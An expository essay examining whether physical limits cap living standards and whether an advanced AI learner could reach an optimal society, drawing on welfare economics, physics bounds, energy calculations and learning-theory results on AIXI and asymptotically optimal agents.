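# Advanced AI, the physical ceiling on living standards and the idea of an optimal society

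## The claim and the steps it rests on

An optimal society is one at least as good as every other society that people could bring about from their current situation. Plato described an ideal society in the *Republic*, and Thomas More gave the genre its name with *Utopia* in 1516. Both described institutions (who rules, who owns what, how children grow up) and largely took the technology of their day for granted. A newer version of the idea starts from physics. Matter, energy and time are finite, and the laws of nature limit what anyone can do with them, so there should be a maximum that a civilisation can achieve. The methods for reaching that maximum are a kind of knowledge, which a good enough learner can acquire. A learner here is any system that improves its choices from experience, such as a person, a whole society or an AI.

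The claim is that physics sets an upper limit on how well people can live, and that a sufficiently capable learner, such as an advanced AI, could find out how to reach it. On this view, a society that used this knowledge would be the best possible, so people should aim for it.

This sounds like a single thought, but it takes at least six premises to get from one end to the other:

1. Physics sets a ceiling on what a civilisation can do.
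2. A sufficiently capable learner could find the knowledge needed to reach that ceiling.
3. People, or an AI acting for them, could apply that knowledge to a society of many people who have their own information and their own aims.
4. A standard of living tracks welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them, and a society can maximise it.
5. Some ranking of societies puts one of them at the top.
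6. Aiming at the best society is a good way to get something near it.

Physicists can argue about premise 1, and learning theorists about premise 2, without considering what makes a life good, so the step to premise 4 needs care. A civilisation that captured all the light of its star would be close to a ceiling of some kind, but its members could still be miserable. Premise 6 is a separate claim about strategy. Even if we knew where the best outcome lay, heading straight for it could go badly, as it could for a walker in fog who knows that the highest summit is due north.

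### Welfare, utility and the division of a harvest

Premises 4 and 5 depend on a few terms from economics and philosophy. A person's standard of living is the goods, services and conditions available to them, such as income, housing, clean air and a nearby hospital. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Two sisters may earn the same salary and live in identical flats on the same street, but if one has constant back pain and no friends, her welfare is probably lower even though their standard of living is the same. If "conditions" included freedom from pain and having friends, the standard of living would be as hard to maximise as welfare, and it would lose the appeal of being easier to measure.

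Economists usually use "utility" to mean a number that represents how high an option ranks in someone's preferences. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 300, 2 and 1. Both sets give the same order, and neither shows how much she likes tea. Philosophers often use "utility" to mean welfare itself, which involves more than the order of someone's preferences. People sometimes prefer things that are bad for them, such as smoking. Adding one person's welfare to another's also requires numbers on a common scale, which an order of preferences doesn't provide.

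The feasible set is everything that someone could bring about from a given starting point. For a family with a free Saturday and £40, it includes a trip to the cinema or the beach but not to Rome. For a society, it includes every form of society that people could reach from the present one. The physical ceiling is only the outer limit of that set. A society may be consistent with the laws of nature and still be impossible to reach from the present one.

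A social welfare function is a rule that ranks whole societies, usually by their members' welfare or preferences. Parents apply a small-scale version when they weigh a move that suits one child but not the other, even if they couldn't write the rule down.

Pareto efficiency is a much weaker test. An arrangement is Pareto efficient when no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If two children swap sandwiches and both prefer what they end up with, the arrangement before the swap was inefficient. Economists like the test because it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, but for the same reason it rarely settles which of two arrangements is better.

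Suppose that Ana and Ben have 100 sacks of grain to divide, in whole sacks, and that each would always rather have more. The feasible set contains every division that adds up to 100 or less. Giving them 45 sacks each is inefficient, because either of them could have the ten unused sacks without taking any from the other. Every division that uses all the grain is efficient, and there are 101 of these, from 100 sacks for Ana and none for Ben to the reverse. Giving Ana everything is therefore efficient even if Ben starves. But it is not a Pareto improvement on 45 sacks each, because Ben would be worse off. The reverse change would make Ana worse off, so the Pareto test cannot rank the two divisions.

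To choose among the 101 divisions, Ana and Ben need a social welfare function, and respectable ones rank the divisions differently. In this example, each extra sack adds less welfare than the one before, and Ana gets twice as much welfare as Ben from the same amount of grain. Her welfare is 2√a when she has *a* sacks, and his is √b when he has *b*. The table compares three divisions, with the highest score under each rule in bold.

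| Sacks for Ana | Sacks for Ben | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | **22.4** | 4.5 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 7.1 | **100** |
| 20 | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 | **8.9** | 80 |

These divisions also win when all 101 are compared. A utilitarian, who adds welfare up, gives Ana 80 sacks because she gets more out of grain. Someone who cares only about the worse-off person gives Ben 80 sacks for the same reason. Multiplying the two people's welfare, a rule that goes back to the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, leads to an even split.

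No fact about soil or grain decides between the three rules. With 1,000 sacks, the same rules give Ana 800, 500 and 200, so a society would still have to choose between them even if it raised production to the physical ceiling. The example also makes the problem easier by assuming that Ana and Ben could find out the factor of two in Ana's favour. Premise 5 requires an answer to both problems, for billions of people and for many goods besides grain.

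### Who holds something like the claim

None of the four writers who come closest asserts all six premises.

The best-known label for premise 1 is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "technological maturity", a state in which a civilisation's control over nature is close to the maximum possible. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes something like premises 2 and 3, namely that people develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safely and ethically, and then use it well. Human labour then no longer serves any practical purpose, and people can reshape human nature itself. Bostrom takes the remaining challenge to be philosophical and spiritual: what people would do in such a "solved world", and what would give their lives meaning. If these questions cast doubt on any premise, it is premise 4. If a life can have every good that technology provides and still lack a point, the standard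 of living is a poor guide to welfare in a solved world, which is where the claim most relies on it.

The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic about knowledge and much more skeptical of ideal societies. In an email exchange with John Horgan, published as *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he attributed all evils to a lack of knowledge and said that the laws of physics are the only insurmountable obstacles to creating more of it. He counts war among those evils, so he means this to cover societies as well as machines. His view includes a strong form of premise 2 and much of premise 3. But when Horgan asked him to describe his utopia, Deutsch replied that he opposes utopianism, that progress comes only through piecemeal and tentative improvements, and that the world will never be perfected. He therefore rejects premise 6 and sees no need for premise 5.

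Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposes a candidate for the top of the ranking. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he describes a "meta-society" of many small, self-governing city-states under a central government that enforces a few ground rules. He argues that it is near-optimal because people who recognised a better social order could copy it in their own city-states. He modelled this argument on a theorem by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter about AIXI, an idealised AI that is optimal if given unrealistic amounts of computing power. Goertzel similarly assumes that society has so much land and so many resources that nobody has to fight over them. He offers the argument as a heuristic with loopholes still to close, and he expects real societies to approach the meta-society without fully reaching it. He adds that a superhuman AI would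 have to choose to respect the arrangement, a condition that matters for any version of the claim involving AI. He doesn't use premise 4, because he never measures anyone's standard of living.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes about a nearer future. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sketches a world with powerful AI in which everything goes right, and he presents the details as educated guesses. He describes such AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains as machines with the ability of Nobel Prize winners across many fields. In January 2026 he expected them within a year or two. Amodei accepts that physical laws are absolute, but he expects other bottlenecks to limit progress first. He also thinks that people can absorb only so much change at once and that a fairly tame pace is good for society.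 He argues only for very large improvements, which can happen even if there is no optimal society.

The claim requires all six premises to be true together, so it is not enough to take each premise from whichever writer defends it. The support these writers give one premise often counts against another. Goertzel's near-optimal society depends on resources so plentiful that scarcity hardly matters, whereas the physical ceiling in premise 1 is a limit on resources. Deutsch is confident that people can solve their problems, but he also expects that new ones will always follow.

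### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Premise 2 doesn't specify how capable "sufficiently capable" is, but current AI gives a sense of scale. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers dating from 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The research group METR tracks a more ordinary kind of ability with its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's original plot, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November 2026 with more open-ended tasks and tasks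 that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that if the standard is 80% success instead of half, the horizon on METR's chart grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

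The trend in time horizons is better established than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Everyday research is also harder for the models than test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, so the horizon for 50% success on that work is a few hours at most. Naam estimates that the horizon for 80% success on real work is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

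METR's tests of judgement are more relevant than any of these lengths to the hope that an AI could design a society. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too. METR rated the best models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates them "borderline above the bar". But much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success, and this works best where a computer can check the answer at once. A computer cannot check a society that way, because the results take decades to come in and people who look at the same results disagree about whether they amount to success.

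## What the laws of physics allow a civilisation to do

Technological maturity, the state close to the ceiling in premise 1, could be possible without anyone ever reaching it. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) addresses this gap with the Technological Completion Conjecture: if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A technology is possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics and with material constraints. The conjecture concerns capabilities such as flight, not the particular means, such as balloons or jets. It implies that research funding can change when people gain a capability but not, in the long run, whether they do.

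Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, supports the conjecture with machines that appeared long after someone imagined them. Leonardo da Vinci envisioned flight by airscrew centuries before the helicopter, and by 1991 engineers had built most of the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they leave out the imagined machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg grants that there must be such machines, since time and resources are finite and the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts. With ten kinds of part and 100 places to put them, there are 10¹⁰⁰ designs, against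 roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. He finds this objection uninteresting, because what matters to him is whether an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability that someone wanted. That is a fair reply for flight, which many designs can achieve, but it fails for a capability that only a handful of the 10¹⁰⁰ designs provide, if nothing distinguishes those designs from the rest.

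The conjecture also assumes that development continues. A complete technology would include every possible weapon, and Sandberg points out that nuclear chain reactions might have turned out to need only household ingredients. A discovery of that kind could destroy the civilisation and its research with it, so the assumption becomes less safe as development proceeds.

### What maturity would include, and what would stay scarce

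In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom describes capabilities that go well beyond making goods cheap. Nanobots could condition people's bodies while they sleep, making exercise unnecessary, and an AI could edit knowledge and skills into their brains without any study. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* reports that Bostrom thinks parents might slightly harm their children by raising them themselves, because an AI could do it better. The most extreme case is what Bostrom calls a "plastic" utopia, where people can reshape their bodies and mental states as they like. He calls this power over oneself "autopotency", a term explained in ToSummarise.com's *New Book Summary*.

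Some things would stay scarce even then. Only one person can come first in a race, and nobody can have full control over others unless they give up control themselves. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts Bostrom's list of exceptions but argues that Bostrom underrates them. Evolution requires only that some lineages reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits responsible. Once one advanced AI system can copy itself and keep its descendants' design stable, its lineage can grow exponentially, and everyone else must compete with it for land and energy. A superintelligence that wanted to turn a mountain into candy would have to compete with thousands of others that wanted to use the mountain differently.

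Schwitzgebel guesses that futures without such competition are unstable, though a civilisation able to enforce limits on copying might prove him wrong. His argument still shows that premise 1 is ambiguous, because a civilisation can do much more with a mountain than each of its members can when they all want it at once.

### Five physical bounds

The table gives five limits on any technology. In the formulas, k is Boltzmann's constant (which relates temperature to energy), h is Planck's constant, ħ is h divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light.

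| Bound | Formula | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | E ≥ kT ln 2 | The energy needed to erase one bit at temperature T |
| Margolus–Levitin theorem | t ≥ h/4E | The time a system with average energy E (above its lowest possible energy) needs to reach a fully distinguishable state |
| Bekenstein bound | I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | The number of bits that fit in a ball of radius R containing energy E |
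| Speed of light | d ≤ ct | The distance that any signal or spacecraft covers in time t |
| Carnot efficiency | η ≤ 1 − T_cold/T_hot | The share of heat that an engine can turn into useful work |

Carnot's bound is the closest to current practice. Sunlight has the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin, and the Earth is at about 300, so no device on Earth can turn more than about 95% of sunlight into work. Ordinary solar panels already convert a little over 20%, so no civilisation could get five times as much electricity as they do from the same area of sunlight.

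Computing has much more room for improvement. Erasing a bit turns two possible states (0 and 1) into one, which must increase the disorder of the surroundings by releasing heat. The minimum heat per bit, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and a hundred times smaller at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space. A reversible computer, which never erases anything, could in principle go below this limit.

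The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a civilisation could compute with a given amount of energy. If a kilogram of matter could use its whole mass as energy, it could pass through at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ distinguishable states per second. Packed into a litre, it would reach hundreds of millions of degrees. The limit for a computer that has to stay solid is much lower.

The Bekenstein bound implies that a finite region has only finitely many distinguishable states. In classical physics, a marble in a box has infinitely many possible positions, such as 3 cm from the wall, 3.1 cm or 3.14 cm. In quantum mechanics, telling two nearby positions apart requires short wavelengths, and shorter wavelengths require more energy. Limited energy in the box therefore limits how finely positions can be distinguished, and the number of states is at most 2 to the power of I. Adding energy raises this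 limit until the energy reaches E = Rc⁴/2G, where G is the gravitational constant. Beyond that, the contents collapse into a black hole, so the size of a region alone sets a maximum number of states.

The limit for a kilogram of matter in a ball of 10 cm radius is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits of information. Nobody has come near testing this limit in a laboratory. Physicists rely on it because it follows from combining quantum theory with gravity. If it holds, a civilisation in a finite region has a finite set of options, and a finite set is the easiest case in which to prove that a best option exists.

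### An energy budget for ten billion people

World energy use averages about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The table compares this with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and with the Sun's total output, and shows each amount per person for a population of ten billion. It also shows how long energy use would take to reach each level if it grew by 2.3% a year (tenfold a century) or by 30% a year.

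| Power | Total in watts | Per person | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present world use | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 kilowatts | 0 | 0 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 17 megawatts | 390 | 35 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 38 million gigawatts | 1,330 | 117 |

The sunlight reaching the Earth is about 8,700 times humanity's present energy use, a level that tenfold growth per century would reach in 394 years. Divided equally among ten billion people, it would give each person the output of a large offshore wind turbine at full power. An equal share of the Sun's entire output would give each of them about 1,900 times what all of humanity uses now. With a hundred times as many people, each share would be a hundredth as large.

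Waste heat could stop growth on Earth before a shortage of energy did. If people generated as much power from nuclear fusion as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the Earth's absolute temperature would rise by 19%, or about 50 °C.

Leaving the solar system does not postpone the problem for long. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use would equal the output of the whole Milky Way, about 10³⁷ watts, after some 2,400 years, but light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. If a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it reached would grow with the cube of time. After t years, that volume would grow by a fraction of 3/t per year, which falls below 2.3% after 130 years. Schwitzgebel argues that even if our descendants used 99.99% of the energy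 in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light, they would still have a finite amount. Exponential growth in energy use therefore has to end within a few thousand years.

The laws of physics give little reason to rule out very fast growth soon. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. They put the odds of this happening by 2100, following widespread automation, at about even. They complain that people who cite physical limits as an objection rarely work out how much growth those limits permit.

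The last column of the table begins that calculation. Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply output about 14 times. Even if energy use rose in step, it would stay far below the sunlight reaching the Earth, so fundamental limits don't rule out such a burst this century, though other bottlenecks might stop it much earlier. If output and energy use kept growing at that rate for 35 years, they would use up all that sunlight. A boom that began in 2040 would therefore have to move into space by 2075 or need far less energy for each unit of output.

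### How much room technology has left

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further AI itself could improve, leaving human constraints aside, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough note, written for the research organisation Forethought. They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. Chips now perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, and Landauer's principle allows 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. If a simple operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, the ceiling is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, three million times the present figure. They expect the current kind of chip to improve by a factor of only about 200.

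People could also make more chips. AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would provide 300,000 times as much power for AI. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

Better software contributes the largest factor, 10¹³, but this estimate uses no law of physics. It assumes that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ operations, 10⁵ times its figure for a human lifetime of learning. It adds another 4 to 12 factors of ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not find the best possible brain. The total is 9 to 17 factors of ten, and the midpoint gives 10¹³, which could be too high or too low by a factor of ten thousand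 within that range.

Multiplying the estimates together gives about 10²⁴ times today's effective compute with energy captured on Earth, and 10³³ times with all the Sun's light. Even if both totals are a billion times too high, AI is still far from a physical ceiling. These totals don't measure how much a society would gain from the extra computation.

We should expect technology to stop improving at some point. Vinding's *What might we infer about optimized futures?* uses the term "optimized futures" for those in which key technologies, such as computing and materials, have become practically impossible to improve. He argues that agents with goals want efficient means, so they keep improving their tools as long as it is worthwhile. This fits well with history, in which technology has advanced without anyone planning the whole. Vinding calls such futures "plausible", by which he means perhaps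 more than 10% likely.

One objection is that current physics may be wrong about the limits, and that there may be hidden potential far beyond them. Vinding replies that people would presumably discover and exhaust that potential too, only later and at a more extreme point. His reply makes it likely that there are limits of some kind, even if the figures above need large revisions, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone will reach them. In saying that people would "presumably" get there, Vinding assumes the completion conjecture, so anything that could falsify the conjecture could also leave technology well short of its optimum.

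Vinding also estimates that, at current rates of growth, computing power could reach its physical limit within 250 years. This roughly matches the limit set by the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which allows a kilogram of matter to perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A kilogram of modern computing hardware performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, so reaching the limit would take about 120 doublings, or 240 years at two years per doubling. But a kilogram of matter computing at that limit would be the fireball described above, so progress in usable computers would have to slow down sooner.

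Vinding expects civilisations that reach the same physical limits to converge on similar hardware, but he thinks they could run it with very different values and institutions. He sees strong pressure towards optimal technology and no comparable pressure towards an optimal society.

### Deutsch's dichotomy

David Deutsch draws a more hopeful conclusion from the laws of physics. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, proposes to express all fundamental science as a division between physical transformations that something can cause to happen and those that nothing can. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he had already used this division in an argument about progress:

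1. Take any physical transformation, such as removing every cancer cell from a patient's body.
2. Suppose that nobody could ever achieve it, whatever they knew.
3. Every attempt would then fail, and this would be a regularity in nature that people could test.
4. Regularities in nature have explanations, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
5. So a law of nature forbids the transformation. If no law forbids it, then the supposition in step 2 is false, and someone with the right knowledge could achieve it.

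The argument depends most on step 4. Deutsch treats the absence of brute, inexplicable barriers as a principle of science, and the record of science gives him some support. For example, engineers failed to build perpetual motion machines because of the laws of thermodynamics, even before anyone had written those laws down. Someone who thinks that a few regularities have no explanation can reject the step, but they then need to give an example.

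The larger difficulty comes after step 5, because "achievable given the right knowledge" doesn't mean that anyone will find the knowledge. Suppose a lock has a random 77-digit combination and is so sturdy that trying combinations is the only way to open it. A child who knew the combination could open it in a few minutes. There are 10⁷⁷ combinations, and if each attempt used only as much energy as erasing one bit at room temperature, trying them all would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun will emit about 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime, so the search would take the lifetime output of more than a trillion Suns. The laws of physics allow a lucky guess, but one is too unlikely to rely on.

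Deutsch could answer that finding the combination is a separate transformation from opening the lock. His dichotomy in *The Beginning of Infinity* covers transformations with a given time and given resources, so he can class the search as impossible, or nearly so, and the opening as possible. The dichotomy then holds, but it no longer gives premise 1 the support it needs, because a disease might be curable in the sense that the child can open the lock even though no doctor could ever cure it.

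Random digits are a hard case because a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one, but scientific knowledge has patterns. Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to explore exhaustively. Deutsch thinks people succeed by guessing and then criticising their guesses. This method can shorten a search enormously, but the dichotomy contains no estimate of how much.

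Deutsch himself gives two reasons to expect delays. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says an AI would need experiments to improve its own hardware, and these take time however fast it thinks. He also says nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. Someone in 1900 trying to work out how to produce plentiful electricity by 2000 would not have thought of the uranium atom. A civilisation with limited time and money can't simply buy the knowledge it needs, because it doesn't know which research to fund.

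This kind of unpredictability is also part of why Deutsch rejects utopias. In the same dialogue, the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes Deutsch's motto that solutions create new problems. Antibiotics, for instance, led to resistant bacteria. Deutsch told Horgan that he doesn't expect a final theory in physics either, because each deeper theory will reveal deeper problems. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he applies this to aims as well, arguing that people revise their objectives, like any other ideas, as they learn. A final state of society would have to fully meet a fixed standard, and on Deutsch's view any such standard can be improved.

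The Bekenstein bound seems to count against endless progress, because it limits how many states a finite region with finite energy can have. Bostrom notes that a closed system with finitely many states must eventually either settle into one state forever or start repeating itself. Our descendants' progress therefore cannot be endless if they can only ever reach such a region. This limit hardly matters in practice. The kilogram in its 10 cm ball has about 10 to the power of 8 × 10⁴¹ possible states, and even at 5 × 10⁵⁰ states per second, running through them would take far longer than any period that matters to a civilisation.

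There could still be a ceiling on how good things get, since new states need not be better ones. People might come close to the best while they still had almost everything left to try. Bostrom's idea of maturity sounds most like a final state, but he does not treat it as the goal. According to Cuthbertson, he writes in *Deep Utopia* that people should ask for the optimal trajectory instead of the optimal state.

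## What a learner can be guaranteed to learn

A society can reach the physical ceiling on living standards only if it learns how, and Deutsch's dichotomy leaves open whether any society will. Premise 2 is that a sufficiently capable learner could learn how. One way to test this premise is to ask what mathematicians can prove about a learner with no practical limits.

### AIXI

The best-known learner without such limits is AIXI, the model for Goertzel's argument about his meta-society. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it as an agent that chooses an action at each step, then receives an observation and a number called the reward from its environment. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can. Hutter assumes that the agent has unlimited computation. His only assumption about the environment is that it is computable, meaning that some computer program (possibly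 with random numbers in it) could generate it.

AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the world. It discards the programs that fail to reproduce what has happened so far, and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses count for more. AIXI then takes the action *a* with the highest score:

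score(*a*) = max over *p* of Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · V(*p*, *q*)

The sum is over the surviving programs *q*, and *p* ranges over the policies that begin with *a*. A policy is a rule for what to do after every possible history. V(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward that *p* would collect in the world that *q* generates.

Suppose that only two programs remain, one of 20 bits and one of 23. Switching to a new action yields a total reward of 10 if the shorter program is the true one and nothing if the longer one is. Keeping the current action yields 6 in either case. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward from switching is 10 × 8/9, or about 8.9, and AIXI switches. If the programs were equally long, the expected reward from switching would be 5, and AIXI would keep its current action.

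Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the sum. Hutter also describes a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps, and its computing time is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰¹. A kilogram of matter computing at the Margolus–Levitin limit would need more than 10²⁵⁰ seconds to take that many steps. AIXI is still useful for testing premise 2, because if a guarantee fails even for AIXI, more computing power will not make it hold.

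Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, partly on the basis of a proof that it passes the Pareto test. This is the test Ana and Ben applied to their grain, with environments in place of people. The test is even weaker here, because Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy passes it. For example, the policy of always doing nothing passes because any rival does something at some point. There is a computable environment that runs normally up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 for ever to an agent that does nothing and 0 for ever to one that acts. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good in all of them.

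AIXI's weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the language determines each program's length. A three-bit difference in length was enough to change the decision above. For pure prediction, the choice hardly matters in the long run, because a different language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts.

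The main example is a "dogmatic" prior, where a prior is the set of weights that a learner starts with. For any computable routine, however mediocre, there is a programming language that gives a large weight to the extra hypothesis that the world is normal while the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. If this hypothesis has ten times the weight of all the normal ones together, departing from the routine is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI therefore keeps to the routine as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from doing so. Experience cannot correct the mistake, because the two kinds of hypothesis make identical predictions for an agent that never departs. The change of language needed is small, since every program in the ordinary language needs only about four extra bits in the new one.

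With a prior like this, AIXI could guess the digits of a binary sequence forever and get only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. It would accurately predict the results of its own actions but never learn that other actions would do better. A society whose members were certain that abandoning their customs would bring ruin could likewise keep those customs indefinitely and never discover better ones.

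Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start using what it knows before it knows much, and its initial biases then determine what it observes.

### Optimal in the end

A more modest guarantee would allow any number of early mistakes and require only that the learner eventually does as well as possible. The value of a policy at a given moment is its expected total reward from then on, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best policy's value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

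Suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and another pays out one time in three. A learner that plays the better machine except on steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on is weakly optimal, because the exceptions become a negligible share of all its steps. It isn't strongly optimal, because its expected payoff still falls below the best available on each of those steps.

AIXI meets neither standard. Leike and Hutter listed the strong standard as impossible. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called Inq that meets it if later rewards lose value at a constant rate. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so. It starts with only a finite amount to learn, so its exploration dies away.

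The guarantee is limited because it compares the learner with the best policy from the learner's current state. Suppose an agent falls into a pit where every action gives a reward of 0 forever. The best policy in the pit also gets 0, so the gap is zero and the agent is behaving optimally. A trap is a state like this one, which a learner can enter but never leave, and from which it cannot reach the best outcomes. Leike and Hutter point out that a learner can become weakly optimal by entering traps.

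Cohen and colleagues prove a worse result, assuming only that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever (the "No Heaven" assumption). In such an environment, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly optimal agent, meaning that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible chance. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents.

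The proof works as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, say 50, although it keeps having opportunities to try it again.
2. There is a computable environment that matches the true one up to that point, but in which the 51st attempt leads to maximal reward for ever.
3. Nothing in the agent's experience rules that environment out. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment therefore has to make the 51st attempt.
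4. The same reasoning applies after 51 attempts, and after any other number, so the agent tries everything infinitely often.
5. If one of the things it tries has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is below 0.005%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since an agent with ordinary powers in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. They compare an incapacitated agent to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen.

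Cohen and colleagues note that every asymptotically optimal agent known to them tries everything, whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. So it doesn't help much to reject the assumption, as a believer in an optimal society might do because such a society sounds like a place with near-maximal reward forever.

The better response is to give up the guarantee. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. AIXI can behave in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always pays 0.5, while a second action may start to pay 1 at some unknown time or may never pay anything. Trying the second action is worthwhile at first. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay is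 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the safe 0.5, so AIXI stops trying. If the action begins to pay at step 5,000, AIXI never finds out. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable, and it is, but a learner that behaves this way has no guarantee of reaching the ceiling.

### What no policy can avoid

A simpler case shows that the problem doesn't come from any particular design. Hutter described a pair of worlds, called heaven and hell, in which the first action permanently determines the outcome and no single agent can do well in both. In a version with a safe alternative, the learner can choose between an option that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and an untried option that can't be undone. The untried option gives a reward of 1 at every step forever in the good world and 0 in the bad world.

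Until the learner takes the untried option, it receives 0.5 at every step in both worlds, so it cannot tell which world it is in and must behave the same way in both. Let *f* be the average share of all steps that come after it has taken the option. Regret is how much less a learner obtains than the best policy would have obtained with full knowledge.

- In the good world, the best policy gets 1 per step. The learner gets *f* + 0.5(1 − *f*), so its regret is 0.5(1 − *f*) per step.
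- In the bad world, the best policy gets 0.5 per step. The learner gets 0.5(1 − *f*), so its regret is 0.5*f* per step.

The two regrets always add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. Randomising doesn't help, because it only changes *f*.

| Policy | Regret per step in the good world | Regret per step in the bad world |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the option | 0.5 | 0 |
| Take it at once | 0 | 0.5 |
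| Toss a coin once, at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wait until halfway, then take it | 0.25 | 0.25 |

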